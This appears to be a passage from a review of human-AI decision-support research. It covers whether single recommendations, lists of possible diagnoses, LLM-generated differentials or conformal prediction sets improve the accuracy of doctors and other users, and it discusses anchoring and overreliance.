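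*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment with a simulated control task, gives some support for dividing the work this way. People did worse when they and the computer generated options jointly than when either did it alone. In this task, leaving the final selection to a person instead of the computer reduced performance only slightly, though it increased the person's workload.

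### All the options, three or one

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman came closest to testing the lower steps of the scale against one another. In their 2007 experiment, 18 people played a simulated command task in which they decided which friendly unit should fire on which enemy target. They worked without help and with four kinds of support:

- information such as the distances between units, with no recommended pairing;
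- a list of all the possible pairings;
- the three best pairings;
- the single best pairing.

The researchers call the last three "decision support." They also set the aid to be right either 60% or 80% of the time. People were faster with reliable support of any kind than without help.

When the aid was right 80% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more with all three forms of decision support than with information alone. Listing more options did not eliminate this difference. The three lists may still have differed in how much harm they did, because with only 18 people a modest difference between three options and one would be easy to miss. But the result suggests we shouldn't assume that showing several options will work as well as withholding the recommendation altogether.

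When the aid was right only 60% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy with information support as well. Similarly, in the icing study, pilots with a wrong status display did worse than pilots with no display. Leaving out the recommendation can't prevent this, because a person who reasons carefully from a false fact will often reach a false conclusion.

### A diagnosis is closer to a status display

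A status display can itself contain a single answer, even though these experiments seem to favour withholding one. When the icing aid reported ice on the tail, it gave a diagnosis and left the response to the pilot. For the woman with chest pain, the equivalent diagnosis would be "pulmonary embolism", while a command would be "start a blood thinner". By this comparison, the single diagnosis that medical designers worry about corresponds to the status display, the safer type of display in the icing study.

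Sarter and Schroeder name medicine among the fields where status displays may be preferable. Their result supports an aid that suggests a diagnosis and leaves the treatment to the doctor. It doesn't show that three diagnoses would be better than one, because no pilot saw a list of possible icing problems. The information support in the 2007 experiment is closer to showing a doctor the evidence without a diagnosis, and it made errors less harmful when the aid was fairly reliable.

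### Speed, expertise and planted errors

Pilots in the flight-planning study had more time to question the aid than a pilot landing an iced aircraft would. Their sessions lasted three hours, about half of it training, which left roughly 20 minutes for each flight. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion still accepted the poor route. Doctors also usually have more time than a pilot landing an iced aircraft, and might catch more of an aid's mistakes, but this result suggests that extra time may not be enough.

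Experience did not clearly protect the pilots either. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and the amount or type of flying they had done, though 30 people are too few to rule one out. All the pilots were experienced, so the study can't show whether novices would have done worse. They were also new to the program. Someone who has used an aid for months may have learned where it goes wrong, or may have stopped checking it.

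The researchers in the icing study set the aid to be wrong 30% of the time, which gave people good reason to be suspicious of it. A more accurate aid would mislead people less often, but each mistake might do more harm if they had come to expect good advice. Flight 3 was more natural, since the storms came from real weather data and the bad route from a real weakness in the program, although the researchers had picked the case because the program failed on it. The pilots had seen two sound suggestions by then, so some trust in a third was reasonable.

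None of these experiments separates anchoring from reasonable trust in the aid. The flight-planning study comes nearest to a test of timing, since pilots in the on-request group could study the weather before seeing any computed route. Three of them chose the poor route on flight 3, as did four of the pilots who saw it at the start. A difference of one pilot is no real evidence that seeing the answer first did the harm. The groups also didn't always see the same answer, because pilots who allowed light turbulence and rain in their request got the safer western route from the same program.

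## Does a list of possible diagnoses keep doctors from settling on one too early?

In medicine, premature closure means settling on a diagnosis and no longer looking for others. A wrong suggestion from a diagnostic aid or a doctor's own first guess can cause it, and most trials of lists of possible diagnoses have studied the first guess. The lists usually raised accuracy if they included the right diagnosis, but not otherwise. A recent trial found no advantage to showing a list of five diagnoses instead of a single one.

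### One wrong diagnosis, offered as advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested how doctors respond to a single wrong diagnosis. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine chest X-rays from eight patients each. Every case included a short history and advice consisting of findings and a diagnosis. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two, and plausible but false findings supported the wrong diagnoses. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

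Each doctor saw exactly two wrong diagnoses. About 28% of the radiologists accepted both, and another 28% rejected both. Among the other doctors, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. Overreliance, the share of wrong diagnoses accepted, was therefore about 50% for the radiologists and 62% for the rest. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had written it, but the label had no clear effect on their accuracy.

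Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice may have anchored the doctors and led them to look for features that fitted it. The researchers couldn't test this, because nobody in the study diagnosed the X-rays without advice. They had chosen some of the X-rays because doctors often misread them, so some participants might have made the same mistake alone. The scoring was also generous, since any doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit even if her own diagnosis was also wrong.

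### A list before the first question

Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tried giving doctors diagnostic suggestions before they favoured a diagnosis. They asked 297 general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) in England to diagnose nine simulated patients online. A researcher on the phone answered each GP's questions by putting the relevant finding on the screen. The patients had chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness, and in every case a disease more common than the correct one could explain some of the symptoms. One patient, like the woman in the earlier example, had a pulmonary embolism that a GP could mistake for a chest infection.

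The researchers assigned the GPs at random to three groups.

- **No list:** the GP read the patient's background and complaint, asked questions and gave a diagnosis.
- **Early list:** before asking any questions, the GP saw a list of possible diagnoses for at least 20 seconds. She could bring it back at any time.
- **Late list:** the GP asked her questions and gave a diagnosis first. She then saw the diagnoses that her questions had not yet ruled out, and could ask more or change her mind.

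GPs were right 63% of the time without a list, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. Only the gain from the early list was statistically significant. At that rate, an early list would produce one extra correct diagnosis for about every 17 patients, though the data are compatible with anything from 9 to 146. The gain was similar for easy and hard cases.

The correct diagnosis was always on the lists, which no real aid could guarantee. Kostopoulou and colleagues produced them by entering each patient's background and complaint into DXplain, an existing diagnostic program, and two GPs on the team checked the results. The lists contained 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, so a GP couldn't take the first one as a recommendation.

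The choice of patients also favoured the lists. In all nine cases the right diagnosis was rarer than its main competitor, so a reminder of rarer diseases was likely to help. Ordinary patients usually have the more common disease, and a list might lead some doctors away from it. The trial included no cases where the more common disease was the right diagnosis, so it could not show how often this happens.

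The evidence that early lists work better than late ones is weaker than it looks. Kostopoulou and colleagues compared each list with no list, but don't report comparing the two lists directly. The plausible ranges for diagnostic accuracy overlap, at 66% to 73% with the early list and 62% to 70% with the late one. The late list was also shortened depending on what each GP had asked, so timing was not the only difference.

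GPs with a list didn't ask noticeably more questions or take noticeably longer. If the list helped by widening their thinking, it must have changed which questions they asked or how they interpreted the answers.

### Doctors who find their own diagnosis on the list

*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that two later trials, one in Greece and one with actors playing the patients, also found that early lists improved accuracy. To find out why, the team ran three online experiments with family doctors. They expected a list to make doctors less certain of their first diagnosis, which would lead them to look for more information, weigh it more fairly and change their minds more often.

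In each experiment, a doctor read a short description of a patient, wrote down a diagnosis and rated her certainty from 0 to 10. She then either saw a list of possible diagnoses or did not, received further information and gave a final diagnosis.

In the first experiment, 194 doctors each diagnosed one patient with a list of 18 or 23 diagnoses and one without. After they received further, ambiguous information, their certainty about their first diagnosis fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 without it. They changed their diagnosis 50% of the time with the list and 47% without it. Chance could explain both differences, although for one of the two patients certainty fell reliably further with the list. Doctors who saw the list with their first patient lost more certainty across both patients than those who saw it with their second. The list may also have made them more cautious about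 the next patient, which would hide part of its effect. Some doctors complained that the list was long, distracting and confusing.

The second experiment, with 248 doctors, used a shorter list of 12 diagnoses. Doctors could now request up to seven findings, such as a normal heart tracing, and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each one supported their first diagnosis. The researchers had chosen findings that were meant to be weak evidence for or against it. The average rating was 5.46 without the list and 5.82 with it. This difference was small but statistically reliable, and the researchers had expected the list to lower the ratings.

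Most doctors' first diagnosis was on the list, and Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that seeing it there had reassured them. Ridderikhoff and van Herk had earlier complained that doctors used such lists only to check what they already thought. So in the third experiment, Kourtidis and colleagues removed the most likely diagnosis from the list and asked new doctors to "also consider" the rest. They analyzed only the doctors whose first diagnosis was the one removed.

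| What the doctor saw | Which patient this was | Changed first diagnosis | Average support seen in the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | First of two | 18.0% | 5.50 |
| List including her own diagnosis | Second of two | 9.4% | 5.90 |
| List without her own diagnosis | The only one | 18.9% | 5.57 |

Doctors changed their minds twice as often when their diagnosis was missing from the list as when it was there, probably not by chance. This fits the idea that a list can reinforce a doctor's first guess, which would be confirmation bias rather than anchoring on a machine's suggestion.

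But the order of the patients, shown in the table's second column, could also explain the difference. The researchers always showed the full list with a doctor's second patient, whereas the two higher rates of change come from doctors' first or only patient. A doctor who has learned from one patient that the extra findings reveal little has less reason to expect them to change her mind about the next. The same problem affects the ratings in the second experiment. Keeping the first diagnosis was also often sensible, because it was the most likely one and the findings were uninformative.

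Even with the doctor's own diagnosis removed from it, the list did no better than no list. That seems to conflict with the trials in which early lists raised accuracy, but these doctors had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the list, which makes their situation closer to the late list in the 2014 trial. Kourtidis and colleagues think that stating a diagnosis and a level of certainty may itself have created an anchor. The doctors' initial certainty was also only about 6 out of 10, so there was little overconfidence for the list to correct. Doctors who were more certain at the start requested fewer findings and changed their diagnosis less often, with or without a list.

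A list may work better in longer consultations. Kourtidis and colleagues describe an analysis of GPs' notes from the trial with actors. GPs without the aid mostly recorded observations related to their final diagnosis, while those with it also recorded observations relevant to other possibilities.

### When the right diagnosis is missing

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, varied whether the right diagnosis was on the list. They asked 90 fourth-year medical students to diagnose six simulated emergency patients with breathlessness, and the students could order up to 30 tests for each patient. One group only gave a diagnosis. A second had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third did the same using a list of 17 diagnoses, which included the right one for three of the six patients. The researchers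 used two versions of the list, so each patient's diagnosis was present for some students and absent for others.

| | Final diagnosis correct | Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Confidence (10 to 100) | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 49% | – | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to write down alternatives | 53% | 69% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 89% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
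| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 66% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

Giving students a list that included the right diagnosis raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points. Asking them to think of alternatives themselves raised it by only 4 points, which could be chance. Students, at least, seem to have had more trouble knowing which alternatives to consider than remembering to consider any. The psychology experiments left this open because people in them had to come up with their own alternatives.

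Accuracy was 6 points lower when the list left out the right diagnosis than with no help, though this difference could also be chance. Students with the incomplete list thought of the right diagnosis about as often as those with only the prompt (66% and 69%), but were less likely to make it their final choice (43% and 53%). If the gap in final choices is real, the list did harm by making wrong diagnoses look better rather than by keeping students from thinking of the right one.

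A list that contains the correct diagnosis may also be less helpful to people with more training. In *Diagnostic Errors*, postgraduate trainees made slightly fewer errors with differential checklists than without them, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Kämmer and colleagues removed diagnoses on purpose, whereas a real system fails on particular kinds of patients. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) used lists from an AI that takes a patient's history before the consultation. In the study, 22 doctors at a Japanese university hospital read the histories of 16 real patients, and half the doctors also saw the AI's ten suggestions. The researchers chose the patients so that the AI's list included the correct diagnosis for eight of them. Doctors had two minutes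 per patient and could write down three diagnoses, and their answer counted as correct if any of the three was right.

Overall, doctors with the list were right 57.4% of the time and doctors without it 56.3%. When the list contained the correct diagnosis, doctors with the list were right 84.1% of the time and those without it 72.7%. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, the figures were 30.7% and 38.6%. The pattern is the same as among the students, but with 11 doctors in each group, chance could explain all of these differences.

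Unaided doctors were right for 73% of the patients whose diagnosis the AI had listed and for only 39% of the others. Patients who were hard for the AI were mostly hard for the doctors too, so the list tended to omit the correct diagnosis when doctors most needed help. Sixteen selected patients are not enough to establish how general this pattern is, but it would be expected when a doctor and a program work from the same history.

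Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) published a second analysis of the trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, in which they counted how many of the doctors' diagnoses also appeared on the AI's list. For the patients whose diagnosis the AI had missed, 56.1% of the diagnoses from doctors who saw the list matched something on it, compared with 39.9% from doctors who never saw it. The list's influence was therefore closer to the 16-point difference than to the full 56.1%.

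Across all 16 patients, the list changed doctors' first choices less than their later ones. The share of matching diagnoses rose by 10 percentage points for their first choice, the diagnosis they thought most likely, and 19 points for their third. Doctors seem to have used the list partly to fill the remaining spaces on the answer sheet.

### Language models as the source of the list

Older diagnostic programs needed a doctor to enter findings one by one, while a language model can read a whole case report. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues tested AMIE, a medical model from Google, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two of the study's twenty internal medicine specialists read each case, and both first listed three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using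 internet search and medical references, and the other could also consult AMIE in a chat window. The suggested opening prompt was a request for the ten most likely diagnoses, with reasons.

| | Correct diagnosis in first place | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors after using search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors after using AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
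| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE helped doctors list the right diagnosis more often than search did. The right diagnosis was added to the doctor's list in 73 cases after using AMIE and in 37 after using search. It dropped off the list in 11 cases with AMIE and 12 with search. Working back from these counts shows that doctors had listed the right diagnosis in about 31% of cases before using AMIE and about 36% before using search. The gain was about 20 percentage points with AMIE and 8 with search, a larger difference than in the final figures.

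AMIE did much less to help doctors choose among the possibilities. They put the right diagnosis first in 25.2% of cases after using it, barely more than the 24.3% after search. When a patient needs treatment that day, the first diagnosis on the list may matter more than those further down. The doctors' lists also grew from an average of 6.4 diagnoses to 7.6 with AMIE and 6.9 with search, and a longer list is more likely to contain the right diagnosis.

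The doctors who used AMIE also did worse than AMIE alone. McDuff and colleagues report from interviews that doctors tended to anchor on their own first list, and note that having to write one may have made this worse. Anchoring on their own answers led the doctors to rely too little on AMIE. The interviews also suggest other reasons for the worse results, such as follow-up questions that led the model towards wrong conclusions, but the study didn't measure how much each contributed.

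AMIE was built on PaLM 2, a language model that newer ones surpassed long ago, so we can infer little about current systems from its accuracy. The cases were also diagnostic puzzles that experts had selected and written up for a medical journal, with far more complete information than a doctor has when first seeing a patient.

### Five diagnoses or one

Unlike the trials discussed so far, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared a list with a single recommendation from the same system, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. As a control group, 24 of them worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats. The first gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed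 the five most likely diagnoses in order, with a short reason for each. The third, which the researchers call chain-of-thought, explained step by step how the model reached one diagnosis.

| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's diagnosis correct (for the list, the first one) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
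| Overreliance when the explanation was also wrong | 31% | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the list did slightly worse than those who saw a single diagnosis, but the difference is far too small to be meaningful with groups of this size. Only those who saw step-by-step reasoning did clearly better than those working without AI. When the list's first diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80% of the time (last row). When the explanation was right but the diagnosis was wrong, they gave the wrong diagnosis 63% of the time with the list and 25% of the time with the single diagnosis.

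Adding four alternatives appeared to make people much more likely to follow a wrong answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. They draw on research with fault trees, which are branching diagrams of possible causes, showing that the more branches people see, the less likely they are to think of a missing one. The medical students' results don't fit this explanation well, since an incomplete list of 17 hardly stopped them from thinking of the missing diagnosis. The explanation also can't account for why the radiologists chose the first item so often instead of another on the list.

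The trial can't rule out a simpler explanation. GPT-4 produced each format separately and made different mistakes in each. The single diagnosis was wrong for 5 of the 20 patients, while the first item on the list was wrong for 7. The extra errors may have been tempting ones that radiologists would also have made alone. Spitzer and colleagues don't report how often the control group gave the same wrong answers. In Harada's trial, that comparison cut the list's apparent influence from 56% to 16 percentage points.

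The researchers tried to correct for the differences in GPT-4's accuracy in two ways, which gave different results. After a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was right, the step-by-step group still did better than the list group. But when they kept only the patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the list group did as well as any, with an accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 94.0% for step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% for the single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. Accuracy that high suggests GPT-4 was right about most of these patients. So the list seems to do no harm when its first item is correct, but how much harm it does otherwise is uncertain.

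### Length, timing and completeness

None of these experiments varied only the length of the list. Kourtidis and colleagues shortened theirs after doctors complained, but the shorter list still didn't make doctors less certain. Longer lists are clearly more likely to include the right answer. The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's ten about twice as often as it was AMIE's first, and GPT-4 included it 65% of the time with one diagnosis and 80% with five. But longer lists also take more time to read and make the choice harder. Kämmer's students spent about one minute longer on each patient with a list of 17 than with no help, although the GPs in the 2014 trial took no longer overall.

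Depending on when the list appears, the doctor may anchor on her own first answer or on the list's. If she sees the list after making a diagnosis, she may look for her own answer on it, as Kourtidis and colleagues suspected, or keep to her own list, as the doctors using AMIE did. Showing the list earlier avoids this, but an early list has to rely on little more than the patient's age, history and complaint, so it can't be short. It also has to appear automatically, because doctors may not ask for it. In a trial of a program called Isabel, cited by Kostopoulou and colleagues, junior doctors sought and read its advice only about 2% of the time.

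Doctors who see the list first may also be more influenced by its mistakes. In Harada's trial, most of the experienced doctors said they had thought of their own diagnoses before checking the AI's list, even though it was available from the start. Most of the interns said they had read the list right after the patient's history. Among interns, 79% of diagnoses matched the AI's list when they could see it and 53% when they couldn't. For the most senior doctors, the figures were 64% and 56%. Reading the list first could explain the interns' larger shift, but so could inexperience, and only five interns took part.

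Completeness decides whether a list is worth having at all. Suppose a list raises accuracy by one amount when it contains the right diagnosis and lowers it by another when it doesn't. It helps on balance if it contains the right diagnosis more often than this:

break-even share = loss / (gain + loss)

Kämmer's students gained 26 points when the list contained the right diagnosis and lost 6 when it didn't, so the list would help overall if it contained the right diagnosis for more than about 19% of patients. Harada's doctors gained 11.4 points and lost 7.9, which puts their figure at about 41%. Both figures are rough because neither loss was statistically reliable. If the students' true loss was 15 points, which is consistent with the data, their figure would also be nearly 40%. AMIE's lists contained the right diagnosis more often than that, even on very hard cases. But this calculation compares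 having a list with having no aid, and a designer who already has a good single recommendation needs to know whether a list would do better.

An incomplete list could also make doctors overconfident, and a warning may not prevent this. Kämmer and colleagues told their students that the right diagnosis might be missing. When it was, students with a list were still about 10 points more confident on the 100-point scale than those without one.

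## Can a set of candidate answers raise accuracy above a single suggestion?

A doctor who reads a list of possible diagnoses usually doesn't know how often such lists leave out the right one. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vovk and colleagues described in a 2005 book, lets the designer choose that rate. It produces a list of candidate answers, called a prediction set, that gets longer when the system's prediction is less certain. In experiments, people chose more accurately with these sets than with lists of a fixed length. Compared with a single suggestion, the sets raised accuracy when the system's first answer was often wrong and lowered it when that answer was right.

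### How the system decides what to show

1. The designer collects past patients whose correct diagnosis is certain, leaving out any that the system learned from.
2. Each patient gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the correct diagnosis. If it gave pneumonia 80% and the patient had pneumonia, the score is 0.20. A high score means the system did badly.
3. The designer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks a cut-off. With n past patients and a 90% target, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
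4. For a new patient, the system shows every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is at or below the cut-off.

With 19 past patients, (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 28% to appear in the set. Here is the calculation for the woman with chest pain from the earlier example.

| Diagnosis | Probability | 1 − probability | On the screen? |
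|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 60% | 0.40 | Yes |
| Pneumonia | 30% | 0.70 | Yes |
| Muscular chest pain | 10% | 0.90 | No |

The doctor therefore sees pulmonary embolism and pneumonia. The calculation uses n + 1 because the new patient's correct diagnosis also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If she resembles the 19 past patients, that score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. In 18 of them it is no higher than the cut-off, which gives 90%.

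This argument holds even if the system's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor system gets high scores on past patients, which raises the cut-off and makes the sets longer.

The number of diagnoses shown also varies by patient. If the system gave embolism 95%, the doctor would see only embolism, just as she would with a single recommendation. With probabilities of 36%, 33% and 31%, she would see all three diagnoses. If four diagnoses had 25% each, none would pass the threshold, so the designer needs a rule for an empty set, such as letting the doctor choose freely.

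### What the 90% covers

The 90% is an average over many patients like the past ones, not the chance that this patient's set contains the correct diagnosis. Suppose the system gives another patient 50% for embolism, 27% for pneumonia and 23% for muscular pain, so only embolism passes the cut-off. If those probabilities are accurate, the set omits the correct diagnosis for half of the patients like her, even though the screen shows 90%. Other patients' sets are right more often, which brings the average up to 90%.

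Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee for every individual case the rate at which sets contain the correct answer. A designer can guarantee that rate for each group by calculating separate cut-offs, but in the researchers' trials with online participants, this made the benefits more unequal between groups. A group that is hard for the system needs longer sets to reach the same rate, and people tend to choose less accurately from longer sets. The researchers recommend aiming for sets of equal length across groups instead.

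The guarantee also fails if new patients differ from those used to set the cut-off. A cut-off based on summer patients may be wrong during a winter flu epidemic, when pneumonia is more common and may look different.

Nineteen past patients are also too few to rely on. The 90% is an average over all the groups of 19 that the designer might have collected. By the standard formula, the true rate for any one group will usually lie between 77% and 98%, compared with 88% to 92% for a group of 1,000. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee that holds for any number of past cases may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use too few.

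### Sets that contain what the first answer missed

When a system's first answer is wrong, a set of candidate answers often still contains the right one. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which tested models that classify cancers, the set contained the right answer in 79.7% of the cases the models got wrong. In one patient's set, three results left her status uncertain for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, so the doctor knew which further test to order.

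The 79.7% figure is for the models alone, and a doctor would still have to pick the right answer from the set. Sets can also include distracting answers. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, a study of how models grade abnormal cervical cells, the sets reliably included the correct grade but often added unlikely ones.

### Sets against lists of three

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better with conformal sets than with lists that always contain three answers. They gave each of 450 online participants one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or sorting names from Wikipedia into types such as "athlete" and "political party". On each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the system's three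 most likely answers and 50 saw a conformal set.

The researchers tuned the sets to contain the right answer about as often as the lists did, and told participants the rate. The last two rows of the table give differences in people's accuracy, measured in standard deviations.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's first answer correct | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| List of three contains the right answer | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
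| Conformal set contains the right answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Gain from conformal sets over no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gain from conformal sets over lists of three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the lists on all three tasks, by margins that chance would not easily explain. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with lists.

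No group saw a single suggestion, but the system's own accuracy gives an idea of how well such a group could have done. Someone who accepted its first answer for every Reddit comment would have been right 67.2% of the time, 8 percentage points more than people who saw sets. The system alone also beat people who saw sets on the names task. People did better than the system only on the object task, where they did so even without help. These comparisons show what a single suggestion could achieve at best, because people rarely accept every suggestion.

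Conformal sets had their largest advantage over fixed lists when they contained only one answer. Part of the gain therefore came from giving a single recommendation when the system's confidence was high, and a single recommendation gives no protection against anchoring.

### Fewer wrong options, or a signal of doubt?

Conformal sets could help people by removing wrong options and by showing through their length how uncertain the system is. The comparison with lists of three can't separate these effects, because the conformal sets were both shorter on average and variable in length.

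Removing options helps only people who might otherwise pick a wrong one. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) illustrates this with two imaginary users. An expert who recognizes the right answer whenever she sees it is no less accurate when the set gets longer. Someone who guesses at random from a set that includes the right answer is right half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Real people fall somewhere between these two users.

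The best evidence that shorter sets help comes from *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023). In the study, 2,751 people sorted 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". Between them, they saw every set that the method could produce for each photograph. When the set contained the right answer, people chose it more often if the set was short, except with easy photographs. The researchers compared photographs of similar difficulty, which matters because harder ones usually get longer sets.

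A follow-up by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues is consistent with this. On the emotion task, they tested a version of the method that produced longer sets, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49. People were 56.9% accurate with this version and 59.1% accurate with the original, though chance could explain the difference. People did about equally well in both versions when the sets were the same length, but the version with longer sets produced fewer single-answer sets.

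There is less evidence that people use the length of a set as a sign of doubt. In the same study, people with conformal sets chose an answer from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks. These figures were close to the 94%, 92% and 98% rates at which they had been told the sets would contain the right answer. People with lists of three stayed within the list slightly more often than the stated rates justified. The researchers think varying the length may help people judge when to trust a set. But matching the overall rate doesn't show that people rejected the sets that lacked the right answer. A better test would tell some people only how many answers the system can't rule out, without naming them.

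### Sets against a single suggestion

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) included a group that saw a single suggestion, which the other experiments lack. They asked 599 people to label 16 photographs each. Participants saw either no suggestion, the system's first answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set, designed to include the correct label 95% of the time. The single answer and the top ten came with the system's confidence percentages, but the sets did not. Everyone could search all 1,000 possible labels.

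Each person saw four ordinary photographs and twelve that the researchers had altered with heavy blur, snow or frost. The altered photographs were therefore unlike those used to set the cut-off. The researchers also classed photographs as easy or hard, based on the probability the system gave to the correct label. The table shows people's estimated accuracy for the groups with the clearest comparisons.

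| Photographs | Average set length | No suggestion | Single answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 17 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, longer sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

People did better with sets than with the single answer in all three groups of hard photographs here. The single answer was right for 40% of the photographs in the first row, none in the third and 10% in the last, while the sets contained the right label for 90% in each. On the easy altered photographs, the single answer was always right and every set contained the right label, but people with sets did 10 points worse. The loss therefore came from the other labels in the sets or from the missing percentages.

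Longer sets also reduced people's accuracy on ordinary photographs. For hard photographs, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 52.8% when the sets averaged about 52 labels instead of 8.

Across all 16 photographs, people were right 66% of the time with sets, 64% with the top ten, 63% with the single answer and 41% without help. The small advantage for sets depends on the mix of photographs the researchers chose. On the altered photographs, people were about 10 points less accurate with sets than with the single answer when the image was easy, and about 19 points more accurate when it was hard. By the same break-even calculation as for diagnostic lists, sets would give higher accuracy overall if more than about a third of the images were hard (10 / 29).

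In ordinary use, a set of candidate answers would often look the same as a single suggestion. More than half of the sets for the 25,000 unaltered photographs in the researchers' collection contained at most one label.

In an earlier experiment by Babbar and colleagues, participants trusted sets more than single answers and thought them more useful, but with only 15 people in each group, the experiment was too small to compare accuracy. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues point out that Babbar's team also picked some images because the single answer was wrong. In Zhang's larger experiment, people valued the two displays about equally and would have paid $1.70 to use the single answer again and $1.78 to use the sets.

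### Should people have to choose from the set?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared two ways of using a set of candidate answers. Some people could choose only from the set, while others could also select "Other" and pick any of the remaining categories. If the set was empty, everyone could choose any category. Working alone, the system classified 84.8% of the photographs correctly, and people classified 76.0% correctly. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the set, at every target rate that gave competitive results.

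People who must choose from the set will always be wrong when it leaves out the right answer. Letting them choose something else allows them to avoid that mistake, but also to reject the right answer when the set includes it. Suppose 100 patients get sets designed to include the right diagnosis 90% of the time, and it is missing for 10 of them. If doctors who can go outside the set abandon the right diagnosis for 5 of the other 90, they have to find it on their own for more than 5 of the 10 to be more accurate than if they had to choose from the set. That would be difficult if the patients who are hard for the system to diagnose are also hard for doctors, as they mostly were in Harada's trial.

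In the photograph experiment, people who could choose answers outside the set found the correct answer when the set omitted it less often than they missed it when the set included it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez give this as the reason people did better when they had to choose from the set. This is only a partial explanation, because some of those misses were wrong choices from within the set, which the restriction wouldn't prevent.

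When people must choose from the set, a lower target rate gives shorter sets that are easier to choose from, but more of them omit the right answer, making a mistake unavoidable. The best target depends on the users, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez developed a method that tries different cut-offs and learns from people's answers. They assume that someone who finds the right answer in a long set would also have found it in any shorter set that contains it. This lets them use one answer to infer how the person would have done with several other cut-offs.

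Nobody can check that assumption for an individual, because a person can see a given photograph for the first time only once. When the researchers scrambled the data so that the assumption often failed, one version of their method still came within 3.8% of the best possible accuracy.

Conformal sets may not be the ones that help people most. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment in which people did better with sets from a greedy method, which builds a set by making whichever choice looks best at each step. Conformal sets come with a useful guarantee about how often they contain the right answer, but that guarantee doesn't account for which wrong answers will tempt the user.

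*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) extends the forced choice to a series of decisions in a wildfire-fighting game. The system narrows the actions a player can take at each step. With this design, players should do at least as well on average as they or the AI would alone, and a large experiment suggests they may do better than either. The researchers describe the game as a toy and call for tests on real tasks.

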